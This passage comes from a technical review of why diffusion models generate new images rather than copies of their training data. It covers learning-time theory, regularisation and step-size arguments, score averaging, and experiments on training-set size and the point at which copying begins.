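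To explain the order, they analysed a single-neuron denoiser trained on artificial data with two special directions. The data have extra variance along the first, so the covariance reveals it. Along the second, each point's value is either a constant or its negative, with noise added so that the variance matches that of ordinary directions. Only averages of products of four or more coordinates reveal this second direction.

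Let α be the overlap between the neuron's weight vector and the direction it has to learn. A random start gives α ≈ 1/√d. For the covariance direction, each step raises α by an amount proportional to α, so the overlap grows exponentially. For the other direction, the increase is proportional to α³, so with step size η the overlap needs about d/η steps to become large. The step size also has to stay below about 1/d², or the noise from single examples outweighs the progress. Learning this direction therefore takes about d³ steps, compared with roughly d times a logarithmic factor for the covariance direction. Each step uses a new example, so these are also the numbers of examples needed.

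The d³ rule cannot describe the U-Net, because it requires about a billion examples for 32×32 images, while the U-Net began to use higher-order statistics after about 1,000 steps. Bardone and colleagues show that slightly more than d examples are enough if the data's values along the two directions are correlated, because learning the covariance direction then pulls the weights towards the other one. Such a correlation is plausible in photographs, where brightness patterns and edges come from the same objects. Without a constraint that keeps the weight vector at a fixed length, a single neuron's weights can shrink to zero and it learns nothing, though wider networks avoided this in the paper's experiments.

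Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues show that the fixed kernel learns in a similar order. When N lies between d^k and d^(k+1), the network learns polynomials of degree 1 to k, one degree at a time, and degree q takes a time of order d^(q−1). Learning anything quadratic therefore requires N to exceed d², which is about a million for 32×32 grey images. Real networks generate recognisable faces after training on 30,000 images, so they must learn nonlinear structure from far fewer images than this kernel needs.

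If the complex statistics take longer to learn than the image-specific patterns, the network starts copying before it has learned those statistics. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* gives an example with diffusion models trained on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. With 16 symbols and 4 equally likely ways of expanding each one, learning the rules up to level ℓ takes about 16 × 4^(ℓ+1) examples, or 4,096 for three levels, and a proportional number of training steps. A model trained on 16,384 strings learned to write correct new strings before it began to copy. A model trained on 256 strings wrote correct strings only when it copied them from the training set.

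In a deeper, five-level grammar, 1,024 training strings were enough for the model to learn the lower levels but not the two highest. Before the model began copying training strings, the strings it generated were locally correct but wrong as a whole. Two models trained on separate sets of strings made nearly the same predictions, errors included, during this period.

### Overfitting without copying

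The theories above treat fitting the image-specific patterns as the start of memorisation. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) also studies a fixed kernel, but follows the learned denoisers through sampling. In its model, overfitting and copying are separate stages.

They take the limit in which N and d grow together and average over the noise exactly. On the training inputs, the denoiser is the sum of a linear filter and a "bump" for each training image, a correction that acts only on noisy copies of that image. On new images only the linear filter remains. For a version of training with a penalty, which closely imitates stopping at time τ, the filter multiplies principal component k by

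(r + aλ_k)/(r + aλ_k + σ²),  with  r = (1 + σ²)/τ  and  a = 1/(1 + cdτ/N),

where τ has the same units as before, λ_k is the component's variance in the training set, and c is again the amount by which the kernel lies above a straight line.

At the start of training, r is very large and the filter returns the noisy image unchanged. Once r is small, the filter is close to the Wiener filter, λ_k/(λ_k + σ²), as long as a is still near 1. But a begins to fall when τ reaches about N/(cd), and the denoiser then loses the covariance it had learned. The table gives the multiplier for a component with variance 1 at σ = 0.5, using a kernel from Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, f(x) = x + x⁴/12. The Wiener filter's multiplier is 0.80.

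| Training time τ | N = d | N = 32d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

After long training, the filter returns the average image for every new input, as if the input were pure noise. The training loss still approaches zero because the bumps correct the output near each training image. If the denoiser returns the average image at every noise level, the sampling equation becomes dy/dσ = y/σ, where y is measured from the average image. Every path then ends at the average image, so sampling produces neither new images from the true distribution nor copies of the training images.

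The sampling paths never reach the bumps, so the bumps do not produce copies. In high dimensions, a path that starts from random noise is almost perpendicular to every training image, with a normalised overlap of about 1/√d, and a bump affects only inputs close to its own image. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the samples then follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance depends on the training schedule. The kernel approaches D* everywhere and copies the training images only after a training time longer than any fixed power of d.

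The stages differ clearly in their error on new images. With independent pixels of variance 1 and σ = 0.14, the Wiener filter's squared error per pixel is about 0.02. A denoiser that always returns the average image has an error of 1. D* has an error of about 2, because it returns an unrelated training image and the variances of two unrelated images add. At high noise even the best denoiser has an error close to 1, so the middle stage adds little error there.

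The table sets these results beside the earlier theories, in units where the network learns the global structure at a time of order 1.

| Theory | Overfitting begins | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Urfin and colleagues, fixed kernel | About N/d | Only partial unless N exceeds every power of d |
| Bonnaire et al., random features | About N/d | Not separated from overfitting |
| *Bigger Isn’t Always Memorizing*, distance kernel | Fitting the bumps fully takes at least order N/σ^ν | Not separated from overfitting |
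| Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, fixed kernel with sampling | About N/d | After more than any power of d |

The theories agree on when overfitting begins but define memorisation differently, and the earlier calculations did not follow the sampling process. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026), a study of random-feature networks trained on a mixture of two Gaussians, also finds separate times for the onset and completion of memorisation. Only the completion time grows as 1/σ² at low noise.

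Experiments support a gap between the time when the training and test losses diverge and the time when copying begins, but a much smaller one than Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues predict. The U-Nets of Bonnaire et al. began to copy some time after the losses diverged, but both times were proportional to N. If copying took longer than any power of d, then for 32×32 grey images it would start well beyond a billion in these units, and no training run would ever produce copies. Real networks do copy small datasets, so the final stage of the fixed-kernel theory does not describe them.

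### Fixed kernels, single noise levels and simple data

Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves an inner-product kernel unchanged, so the theory based on this kernel cannot explain why the U-Nets of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did worse on scrambled faces. The convolutional kernel that Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues computed for CelebA does depend on which pixels are neighbours, but they have no formula for its eigenvalues on photographs. Their solvable theory therefore explains why copying is delayed, but not which images a convolutional network generates before it starts copying.

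A fixed kernel also rules out feature learning, in which the first layers adapt to the data. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues name feature learning, architectural structure and low-dimensional data as the ways a model could generate more than a Gaussian approximation. Low-dimensional data could also make copying start earlier, because sampling paths confined to a small region would pass closer to the training images.

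All the calculations of learning times assume a separate network for each noise level. When one network handles every level, what it learns at moderate noise, where overfitting comes sooner, also changes its output at low noise. The timing of copying then depends on how strongly the levels influence each other, which none of these models includes. Gradient flow also leaves out the limit that finite steps place on how sharply curved a solution can be.

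The mathematical results also hold only in the limit of very large d. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove their Gaussian result for training times up to about d^(1/6) in the units used here, which is only about 3 for a 32×32 grey image. Their simulations match the formulas well at a few hundred dimensions, but the simulated data are Gaussian with independent pixels, for which the Wiener filter is the best possible denoiser.

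## Theories of which imperfect solution training prefers

Even after very long training, a network need not reach the empirical optimal denoiser D*. Several theories predict that large training steps, small weights or noisy training targets lead to a function that changes less abruptly than D* between training images. The effect on samples can be seen with a training set of two points, −1 and +1.

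### A denoiser with slope one

Suppose sampling uses the exact denoiser, tanh(y/σ²), down to σ = 0.5 and a clipped denoiser below that. The clipped denoiser returns y when y lies between −1 and +1, and otherwise returns the nearer of those two points. Between the points, D(y) = y, so the sampling equation gives dy/dσ = (y − y)/σ = 0 and the sample stays where it is. Outside them, the distance to the nearer point shrinks in proportion to σ, as it does with the exact denoiser.

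The table continues the four paths that started at 10, 1, 0.1 and −3.

| Position at σ = 0.5 | Final sample, exact denoiser | Final sample, clipped denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.234 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.310 | 1 | 0.310 |
| 0.037 | 1 | 0.037 |
| −0.639 | −1 | −0.639 |

Half of all samples now fall strictly between the two data points, and about 16% fall between −0.5 and 0.5. The other half still end exactly on a data point.

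The clipped denoiser has a higher training loss than the exact denoiser because it removes noise that pushes a data point outwards but leaves noise that pushes it into the gap. At low noise, its loss is about σ²/2, half the loss from returning the noisy input unchanged, while the exact denoiser's loss is practically zero.

If D(y) = Ly near zero, the sampling equation makes y proportional to σ^(1−L), so as the noise falls, paths move away from zero when L is above one and towards it when L is below one. With L = 2, halving the noise doubles the distance from zero, until the path reaches a region where the denoiser returns one of the data points. With L = 0.5, the samples collapse onto the midpoint. The best cubic denoiser copied both points because its slope at zero approaches 1.5. Capping the slope at 2 would therefore delay copying but not prevent it. Samples stay in the gap only if the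 slope approaches one as the noise falls.

### Large steps cannot settle at sharp minima

Training might avoid steep functions partly because of the step size η. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and the distance grows. For example, with curvature 50 and step size 0.05, the factor is −1.5. Liang and colleagues' theory of sparse connectivity also starts from this limit on curvature.

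*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) applies it to denoising. The paper studies a two-layer ReLU network trained to output the score of one-dimensional data at a single low noise level, using stochastic gradient descent with fresh noise at every step. The input weights stay fixed at +1 or −1, while the biases and output weights change.

For such a network, the curvature of the loss is large when the slope of the learned function changes a lot, and a low training loss forces large changes in slope. Near a training point, D barely varies, so the slope of the score (D − y)/σ² is about −1/σ². The score is also close to zero at two neighbouring training points, so its average slope between them is about zero. The slope must therefore rise by at least 1/σ² somewhere between them.

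For N training points whose smallest spacing is Δ, the resulting condition at low noise is

η > 4,096σ²/(N²Δ).

Above this step size, no stable minimum has a training loss arbitrarily close to that of D*. With 20 points, a smallest spacing of 0.01 and σ = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.001, provided this noise level is low enough for the theorem to apply. The proof also covers gradient descent on the full loss, so random gradients are not the cause.

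The condition contains σ² because the network is trained to output the score with an unweighted squared error. If the network outputs the clean data point instead, its slope has to change by only about 1 between neighbours, however low the noise. The same reasoning then gives a threshold that does not shrink with σ, so lowering the noise no longer makes a given step size too large. For a network that outputs the noise, the threshold would shrink in proportion to σ. The strength of the effect therefore depends on what the network is trained to output, which varies between diffusion models.

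The guaranteed distance from D* is also tiny. The lower bound on the excess loss is proportional to 1/(A⁴σ⁴), where A is the largest output weight allowed. So that the network can represent D*, Wu and colleagues suggest setting A proportional to 1/σ⁶. The bound then shrinks as σ²⁰, which is 10⁻²⁰ at σ = 0.1. The stability argument explains why large steps favour flatter functions, but the theorem does not establish how much flatter.

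Staying away from D* does not guarantee new samples either, since the denoiser with slope 2 is far from D* between the data points and still copies them. The proof also concerns low noise, which Wu and colleagues justify by arguing that the last sampling steps are important for memorisation. In Dodson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, however, replacing the denoiser below σ = 0.14 had almost no effect on the copying rate.

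At very large step sizes the slope can hardly change, and the network becomes linear. Its samples should approach those of the Wiener filter, as they did in the small experiments that accompany the theorem. These samples are new, but their quality is poor for most data.

### Small weights

Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, also favours functions whose slope changes little. For a two-layer ReLU network with one input, it has essentially the same effect as penalising the total change in slope, ∫|D″(y)| dy. On the two-point data, this total is 2/σ² for the exact denoiser, or 200 at σ = 0.1, compared with 2 for the clipped denoiser.

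Chen trained such networks with weight decay at a fixed noise level. The learned functions closely matched a simple formula. In the notation used here, the denoiser is

D(y, σ) = y/(1 − κσ)  for y between −(1 − κσ) and 1 − κσ,

and outside this interval it returns the nearer data point. With κ = 0 this is the clipped denoiser, and weaker regularisation corresponds to a larger κ. The slope is slightly above one and approaches one as σ falls, so the paths in the interval spread out a little and stop. A path at y when this denoiser takes over ends at y/(1 − κσ).

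A smaller κ gives more new samples and a higher loss. A noisy version of +1 lands in the gap only if the noise pushes it inwards by more than κσ, which happens with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds κ. The table gives the difference between the denoiser's loss and the exact denoiser's, under the assumption that the denoiser takes over at a low noise level.

| κ | Excess loss, relative to returning the input unchanged | Samples strictly between the points |
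|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.075 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0058 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.13% |

Chen proves that these functions are nearly the best compromise between low loss and little change in slope. At low noise, if the relative excess loss must stay below some ε under 0.015, their total change in slope is at most 1 + 8√ε times the smallest possible value. The proof requires κ to be at least about 1.9, so at most 3% of the samples fall in the gap. The theorem therefore explains the shape of the learned function better than it explains why a model would copy nothing.

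In more dimensions there are more directions in which a sample can miss the training points. Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, solve a case where the training points are the origin and a set of vectors x_n at right angles to one another. Their network has one hidden ReLU layer and a linear skip connection. Among all such networks that map every input within a radius ρ of a training point exactly to that point, they take one with the smallest weights. With u_n the unit vector along x_n, it is

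D(y) = Σ_n r_n(u_n·y) u_n.

The function r_n is zero up to ρ, then rises linearly until it reaches ‖x_n‖ at ‖x_n‖ − ρ, and stays constant after that. In every direction, it is the same function as in the one-dimensional case, with ρ in place of κσ.

The coordinate of a finished sample along u_n can therefore be zero, the full length of x_n, or something in between. The points whose coordinates are all zero or full length are the corners of a box, and each corner is the sum of a subset of the training points. With 30 orthogonal vectors, the box has about a billion corners, of which only 31 are training points, counting the origin.

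If the denoiser stays fixed at one noise level while the sample moves, the slope between zero and full length stays above one, and almost every path ends at a corner. In normal sampling, ρ shrinks with the noise and the slope approaches one, so some paths stop on the boundary of the box between corners. Zeno and colleagues call this early stopping, but it results from the sampler's noise schedule and is unrelated to when training ends.

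The simulations used 30 dimensions and a separate network for each of 150 noise levels. In one low-noise network, 429 of the 435 sums of two training points were stable endpoints. In full sampling runs, training points were the most common endpoints, but many samples ended at sums or on the boundary of the box. With ordinary training and no weight decay, the only endpoints were training points and boundary points.

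These new samples depend on errors that the networks make at high noise, which the theory does not cover. In 30 dimensions a noisy training point usually lies about 5.5σ from the original, so a denoiser that fits the noisy data has to return the training point everywhere in a ball of at least that radius. If the high-noise networks were exact, almost every sampling path would already be inside one of these balls when the low-noise networks took over, and would end on a training point.

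A sum of training points is a good sample if each point represents a feature that can be present or absent independently of the others, but the sum of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Photographs are also far from orthogonal, and 50,000 of them cannot be mutually orthogonal in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Averaging the denoiser over nearby inputs

If training favours functions that change slowly, one can model the learned denoiser as D* averaged over nearby inputs. On the two-point data at low noise, D* is almost exactly the sign of y. Its average over the window from y − w to y + w is y/w, clipped between −1 and +1. With w = 1 this is the clipped denoiser. With w = 0.5 the slope is 2 and the samples are copies, and with w = 2 the samples collapse onto the midpoint. To avoid both outcomes, w has to match half the distance between the data points.

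Averaging the denoiser over a symmetric window is the same as averaging the score, and the average of a gradient is the gradient of the average. The averaged score therefore belongs to the density

p_w(y) ∝ exp(average of log p over the window around y).

Ordinary smoothing (kernel density estimation) averages p instead of log p. The difference matters a lot for data that lie on a thin surface in a high-dimensional space, as images probably do. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) show in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* that averaging log p spreads samples along such a surface while keeping them close to it.

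For a flat surface the result is exact. Split a noisy input into a part a along the surface and a part b perpendicular to it. Every training point has b = 0, so the perpendicular distance is the same for all of them and comes out of the sum:

log p = log Σᵢ exp(−‖a − aᵢ‖²/2σ²) − ‖b‖²/2σ² + constant.

Averaging the first term over a window spreads the density along the surface. Averaging the second term only adds a constant, because the mean of ‖b + ξ‖² over a random shift ξ with mean zero is ‖b‖² plus a fixed number. The pull towards the surface therefore does not change. Every output of the denoiser D* is a weighted average of training points, so it lies in the surface, and so does any average of these outputs.

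With 100 directions perpendicular to the surface, σ = 0.05 and a Gaussian window of standard deviation 0.5, samples from the averaged score lie about 0.5 from the surface, while samples from the density smoothed with the same window lie about 5 from it. Chen points out that stopping the sampler early with the exact denoiser has the same defect as smoothing the density, because it only produces training points with added noise.

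For curved surfaces, Farghly and colleagues bound the difference between averaging in all directions and averaging only along the surface. With many training points, the bound is proportional to d*K/τ, where d* is the dimension of the surface, K is how much the window typically changes the distance to the surface, and τ measures how gently the surface curves. For a sphere, τ is the radius.

The theorem requires that the window change the distance to the surface by an amount K of less than τ/96. For a window that extends equally in all directions, K is about w√(d − d*), where w is the window's standard deviation. If 32×32 colour images (d = 3,072) lay on a surface with d* = 20 dimensions, w would have to be below about τ/5,300. But to fill gaps, the window has to be about as wide as the distance between neighbouring training images. The theorem therefore covers only training sets whose images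 are close together relative to the scale on which the surface curves. Few image datasets are likely to meet that condition unless the window mostly follows the surface.

The sampler also affects how often a given denoiser copies training points. Farghly and colleagues assume correction steps, which move the samples at each noise level until they follow the smoothed density, and they stop at a small positive noise level. For the two-point data with w = 1, the smoothed density is flat between the points. At σ = 0.01, about 99% of the samples would fall in the gap, compared with half for the deterministic sampler above.

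Experiments with score averaging on small problems are consistent with this account. Farghly and colleagues used 100 examples of the handwritten digit 4, after another network had compressed each one to 32 numbers. As the averaging window grew, sampling with the averaged score produced new images that still looked like a 4, while smoothing the density quickly ruined them. For points on a wavy circle, a small window reproduced the waves, a larger one gave a plain circle, and a very large one collapsed the samples onto the centre. Several surfaces can pass through the same training points, and the size of the window determines which one the samples follow.

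This theory assumes the averaging instead of deriving it from training. Chen provides some evidence that training produces it. Two-layer networks trained without weight decay on points around a circle learned a smoother score than the exact one, mainly along the circle. Their samples lay on nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon. For faces, a straight line between two training images would pass through blurred mixtures of them, so real networks must interpolate in some other way, or between much closer images.

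### Do noisy training targets fill the gaps?

Another theory attributes new samples to randomness in the training targets. The target for a noisy input y is the clean point that produced it, which equals D*(y) only on average. For the two-point data, the variance of the target given y is 1 − tanh²(y/σ²). At σ = 0.5, the variance is 1 halfway between the points, where the target is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and about 0.001 at the points.

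Vastola (2025), in *Generalization through variance*, argues that training has a useful bias, because the network makes its largest errors in the gaps between data points. The theory averages the distributions generated by many networks, each trained on a different random draw of P noisy examples. The result is equivalent to adding random noise to the sampling equation, with the most noise where the training targets vary most. For a linear model with F fixed features, the noise variance is proportional to F/P. If the learned score is right on average, samples differ from the training set only because of this noise.

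A single training image leaves no uncertainty about the target, so the theory predicts only copies of it. The variance is concentrated along the surface where the data lie, so new samples should stay near that surface. For the data points −1, 0 and +1, the average distribution from 100 linear models put more probability between the points as F/P rose, and also when sampling stopped at a higher noise level.

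Vastola also notes that extra noise can have the opposite effect. In its simplest form, the noise makes paths leave the noisy regions sooner, which reduces the probability there. Gap filling may require errors that persist from one noise level to the next, and features shared across noise levels could produce such errors.

The theory averages over networks, with the added noise representing the differences between training runs. If that noise were large, two networks should turn the same starting noise into different images, but Kadkhodaie and colleagues did not find this with large training sets. Vastola responds that sampling averages out many of the errors in the score. This would explain why the networks agree, but it also leaves less variation to explain the new samples.

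In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025), Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues directly tested the role of the noisy targets. Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction from noise to data along straight lines. Its time t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for data and corresponds to σ = (1 − t)/t. They first measured how closely each random target agreed with the exact average. For 50,000 points in the plane, the two differed until intermediate or late times. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, they were almost the same from t = 0.2 (σ = 4) down to zero noise. On photographs shrunk to several sizes, the two agreed earlier for larger images.

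Dimension has this effect because distances between images grow with the number of pixels. If pixel values have variance 0.25, two unrelated CIFAR-10 images differ by a squared distance of about 1,536. At σ = 4, the weight of an unrelated image in D* is typically e⁻⁴⁸ times that of the image that produced the noisy input, so even 50,000 such images have negligible total weight. In two dimensions, 50,000 points lie so close together that many share the weight until the noise is very low.

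Bertrand and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on 64×64 CelebA faces with less noisy targets. For each noisy input, they averaged the targets from up to 1,000 training images, weighted as in the exact formula. They always included the image that had produced the input, because leaving it out would bias the average. FID did not get worse on training or test images and improved modestly as the averages included more images.

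This is good evidence that noisy targets do not improve the samples, but weaker evidence about copying. A model that copied more could also have a better FID, and the comparison did not test for copying.

To find where new samples come from, Bertrand and colleagues followed the exact formula for the first part of sampling and a trained network for the rest. When they switched to the network at a noise level of σ = 4 or above, the samples were as far from the training images as the network's own samples. When they switched at σ = 1.5, the result was almost the same image that the exact formula would have generated. They conclude that generalisation comes from the network's failure to fit the exact formula early in sampling. Their 34-million-parameter networks missed the exact formula by more as the training set grew, mainly around σ = 6 and again near zero noise, where errors come too late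 to create a new image.

The dimension of the data accounts for part of the disagreement. In Vastola's one- and two-dimensional examples, noisy inputs often land between the data points, where the targets conflict. Noisy CIFAR-10 images almost never land there. The midpoint between two unrelated images is about 20 from each, so at σ = 1 the noise would have to move one image 20 standard deviations directly towards the other. The network therefore receives no training targets in such a gap, and its output there depends on how it extends what it learned elsewhere.

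Conflicting targets occur for images at high noise, roughly above σ = 4, but samples were still new when the exact formula replaced the network throughout that range. These targets could therefore contribute only indirectly, by changing the network's output at lower noise, since one network handles all noise levels. The FID results with averaged targets suggest that any such effect does not help image quality.

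## Training experiments: dataset size, training time, step size and regularisation

According to theories of training, a network first learns what the images have in common and only much later what is particular to each one. Researchers have tested this on real networks by fixing the architecture and varying the training time, the number of images and the step size. They agree that the training time at which a network starts copying training images grows roughly in proportion to the number of those images, N, but they disagree about how to measure that time. It is less clear how much this result explains about models trained on billions of images.

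### Good samples first, copies later

Bonnaire et al. trained U-Nets on 32×32 greyscale images of faces from CelebA, using between 128 and 32,768 training images. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step size, because an optimiser that adapts its steps would make training times harder to compare. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 faces, computed FID against unseen faces and counted copies of training images with the one-third rule.

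For a network with 4 million parameters, FID stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of training set size. The share of samples that copied training images stayed at zero until about 300 steps per training image and then rose. With 1,024 images, copying would therefore start near 307,000 steps. At 190,000 steps, none of the samples were copies and FID was 35.1. At 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of the samples were copies.

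The two times coincide when 300N = 100,000, or N ≈ 330. With fewer faces, the network begins to copy before its samples are good, so no stopping time gives samples that are both new and good. With 32,768 faces, copying should begin near 9.8 million steps. That network trained for 11 million steps, and its losses on training and unseen images were still close. The run ended too soon after the predicted time to show whether the network was too small to store so many faces or needed more training.

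Among U-Nets with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, doubling the number of channels halved both the time to good samples and the time to copying, so the smallest useful training set hardly depended on network size. The same scaling could explain an earlier result. If every network trains for the same number of steps, the largest dataset that a network begins to copy is proportional to its width. The number of parameters P grows as the square of the width, so this limit grows as √P, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues found for student models imitating a teacher model.

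Bonnaire et al. trained networks on 128 to 512 faces, using every face in every step. After any given number of steps, all the networks had seen each face equally often, but copying began later in proportion to the dataset size N. Larger datasets therefore do not delay copying only because each image comes up less often. The delay fits the argument from the solvable models, in which each face has only a 1/N share of the loss.

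Most diffusion models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Bonnaire et al. tested Adam only on artificial data from a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions. The time to copying was again proportional to N, but both times were much shorter than with plain gradient descent. The figure of 300 steps per image is therefore specific to one training recipe, and only the proportionality is likely to hold for others.

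### Larger networks and other kinds of data

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* trained U-Nets with about half a billion parameters, or at least 30,000 for each training image. Training used Adam for 262,144 steps on subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 2,048 to 16,384 photographs. By the end, the share of samples that were copies ranged from 1% with the largest subset to 100% with the smaller ones. The paper defines the start of memorisation as the step when the gap between the losses on unseen and training images passes a fixed threshold. This step was again roughly proportional to the number of training images, N.

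The network trained on 16,384 photographs reached its lowest FID at about this step, and further training made FID worse. The lowest value was 5.4, measured against the full dataset of 60,000 photographs, and none of the samples were copies. A network with half a billion parameters can therefore generate good new images from about 16,000 examples if training stops early enough.

The proportionality can also be used to choose when to stop training. A fit to runs with at most 2,048 photographs predicted the start of memorisation for 16,384 photographs to within 12%. This is a useful test because the larger run was not used in the fit, although it extends the rule by only a factor of eight.

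A second experiment repeated the comparison of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, but followed the networks throughout training. Two U-Nets were trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same noise at each checkpoint. Their images were nearly identical until memorisation began, after which each network's images became more like its own training faces. Disagreement between networks trained on small datasets can therefore result from training for too long. However, the earlier agreement does not show that the images were good, because the faces were not always coherent.

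The same pattern appeared in text. A transformer with 165 million parameters, trained by masked diffusion on 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters each, first improved on unseen text and later reproduced training passages with a few wrong letters. The researchers also continued training the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion on up to 8,192 captioned pictures. After 8,192 steps, its images were about as similar to their nearest training pictures, measured by SSCD, as those pictures were to each other. After 262,144 steps, the similarity had doubled. In both cases, the training time before memorisation began was proportional to N.

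### Four settings varied on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu made the most systematic comparison. They trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with Adam, giving the network the class of each image. They varied four settings around a default run with 2,048 training images, about 93 million parameters, 16 images per step and a step size of 0.0001.

They took memorisation to start at the step where the test loss begins to diverge from the training loss. They used SSCD similarity to count copies, and measured fidelity by the sliced Wasserstein distance between 2,000 generated images and real ones. Computing this distance involves projecting the images' feature vectors onto many random lines and measuring how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one set into the other. A run's best fidelity is the smallest distance it reaches before memorisation begins.

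| Setting increased | Range | Start of memorisation, in steps | Best fidelity before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Parameters | 3 to 201 million | Sooner | Better |
| Images per step | 16 to 128 | Sooner, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Step size | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Sooner, but by less than in proportion | Better |

The first two rows suggest that the ratio of parameters to images is not all that matters. Adding parameters and removing images both raise this ratio and make memorisation start earlier, but adding parameters improves the best samples and removing images makes them worse. A large network stopped early in training therefore produces better samples than a small network that never copies. Once copying had begun, the share of copied samples grew more slowly with larger training sets.

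Small batches (few images per step) and large steps both improved the best fidelity, but had little effect on how fast copying grew once it had started. In theory, large steps cannot settle at sharply curved minima, and a similar argument applies to the random gradients from small batches. These arguments suggest the right direction for the effect, but they concern where training ends up, and Marion and Wu found the improvement in the middle of training, long before any minimum. The largest step size was also close to the limit above which training diverged, so it could not be raised much further to increase the benefit.

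### Steps or passes through the data

The batch-size result conflicts with the other experiments. According to Marion and Wu, the start of memorisation depends on the number of passes through the training set. A run with 16,384 images and 128 per step should start to memorise after the same number of steps as one with 2,048 images and 16 per step, because both make a full pass every 128 steps. If so, networks trained on every image at every step should start to memorise after the same number of steps whatever the value of N. In the runs of Bonnaire et al., that number grew in proportion to N.

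*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* also contradicts the rule based on passes. In small networks with one hidden layer, memorisation began after nearly the same number of steps whether each step used a few examples or all of them. The paper concludes that the number of steps controls memorisation, rather than the number of times each example is used.

Adam may account for part of the conflict. With few images per step, the gradients are mostly noise, and Adam divides its steps by the size of that noise. Larger batches reduce the noise, so Adam makes faster progress. But noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so an eightfold increase in batch size should speed up training by a factor of at most about 2.8, and Marion and Wu measured about eight. They also used smaller batches, of 16 to 128 images, than the face experiments, which used 128 to 512. No experiment has yet varied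 batch size and optimiser together on the same images, so a stopping time from a small run is safest to reuse with the same optimiser and batch size.

### A distance that falls, rises and falls again

Marion and Wu expected the distance between generated and real images to fall while the network generalised and to rise once it memorised. In the default run, both this distance and FID fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. In supervised learning, the term describes the error on unseen data, which rises while the training error stays low. But on CIFAR-10, the distances to the training and test images rose and fell together.

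It is easy to explain why the two distances agree. Let G be the set of generated images, and let d be a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Then

|d(G, train) − d(G, test)| ≤ d(train, test).

Training and test photographs come from the same source, so the right-hand side is small and the two distances must be close. A model that generates only copies of its training photographs is therefore also close to the test photographs. This probably explains the second fall, when the model has begun to copy heavily, and it is a reason to look for the best fidelity only before memorisation starts.

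The rise in between is harder to explain, because the training loss is low then but the samples are far from the real distribution. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns to remove heavy noise before light noise, which would make the denoiser temporarily inconsistent across noise levels. They split the loss by noise level and found no pattern that supported this.

The fixed-kernel theory of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues is another possible explanation, because the samples in its middle stage are neither good new images nor copies, which would make the distance rise and later fall. But the theory predicts copying only after far more training than is practical. It also predicts that samples collapse onto the average image, and there is no evidence of this in the CIFAR-10 runs.

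The effect may also depend on the dataset. Marion and Wu point out a similar rise and fall in the FID of the faces that Bonnaire et al. generated, most clearly with 1,024 training images, but they did not see it in their experiments on ImageNet. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, the FID curve for 16,384 photographs falls and then rises. Only 1% of that network's samples were copies when training ended, so the run may have stopped before a second fall.

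### When the rule takes longer to learn than the examples

A low FID on photographs cannot show that a new image is correct. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) used data for which a program can check both novelty and correctness. Each example is a string of 36 bits in groups of G, and every group must satisfy a parity rule. Transformers had failed on this kind of data when the groups were large. Wang, Finn and Liu trained diffusion transformers on these strings and recorded the rule time, which is the first training step at which over 90% of the samples obey the rule, and the memorisation time, which is the first at which over 10% are training strings.

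For a transformer with six layers, the memorisation time closely followed

memorisation time ≈ 35 N^1.14 steps.

Doubling the training set therefore multiplies the time by 2.2. With 4,096 strings, the formula gives about 460,000 steps. Group size had almost no effect on the time, so the network took about as long to store strings with an easy rule as strings with a hard one.

The rule time, by contrast, barely depended on N, but it rose from about 1,000 steps for pairs of bits to 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. No transformer learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. For groups of six, the network copied before it learned the rule when it had 1,024 or 2,048 training strings, but with 4,096 to 16,384 it had enough time to learn the rule. Larger transformers learned the rule sooner but also copied sooner, so more parameters did not reliably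 lengthen the interval between the two.

Early stopping thus prevents copying in every case, but when the rule is hard to learn, it leaves new samples that break the rule. Photographs may contain such rules too, though it is unclear how many of them depend on combining many pixels in this way. A rule that fixes how many of the 36 bits are positive is easier. The transformers learned it about as quickly as the parity of two or three bits, because summing the bits is enough to check it.

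Even when the network had learned the rule, almost every group in its new strings also occurred in the training set. This would also be true of a network that had learned the true distribution perfectly. A group of six bits has only 32 valid forms, and the 4,096 training strings contain 24,576 groups, so practically every valid group appears in the training set.

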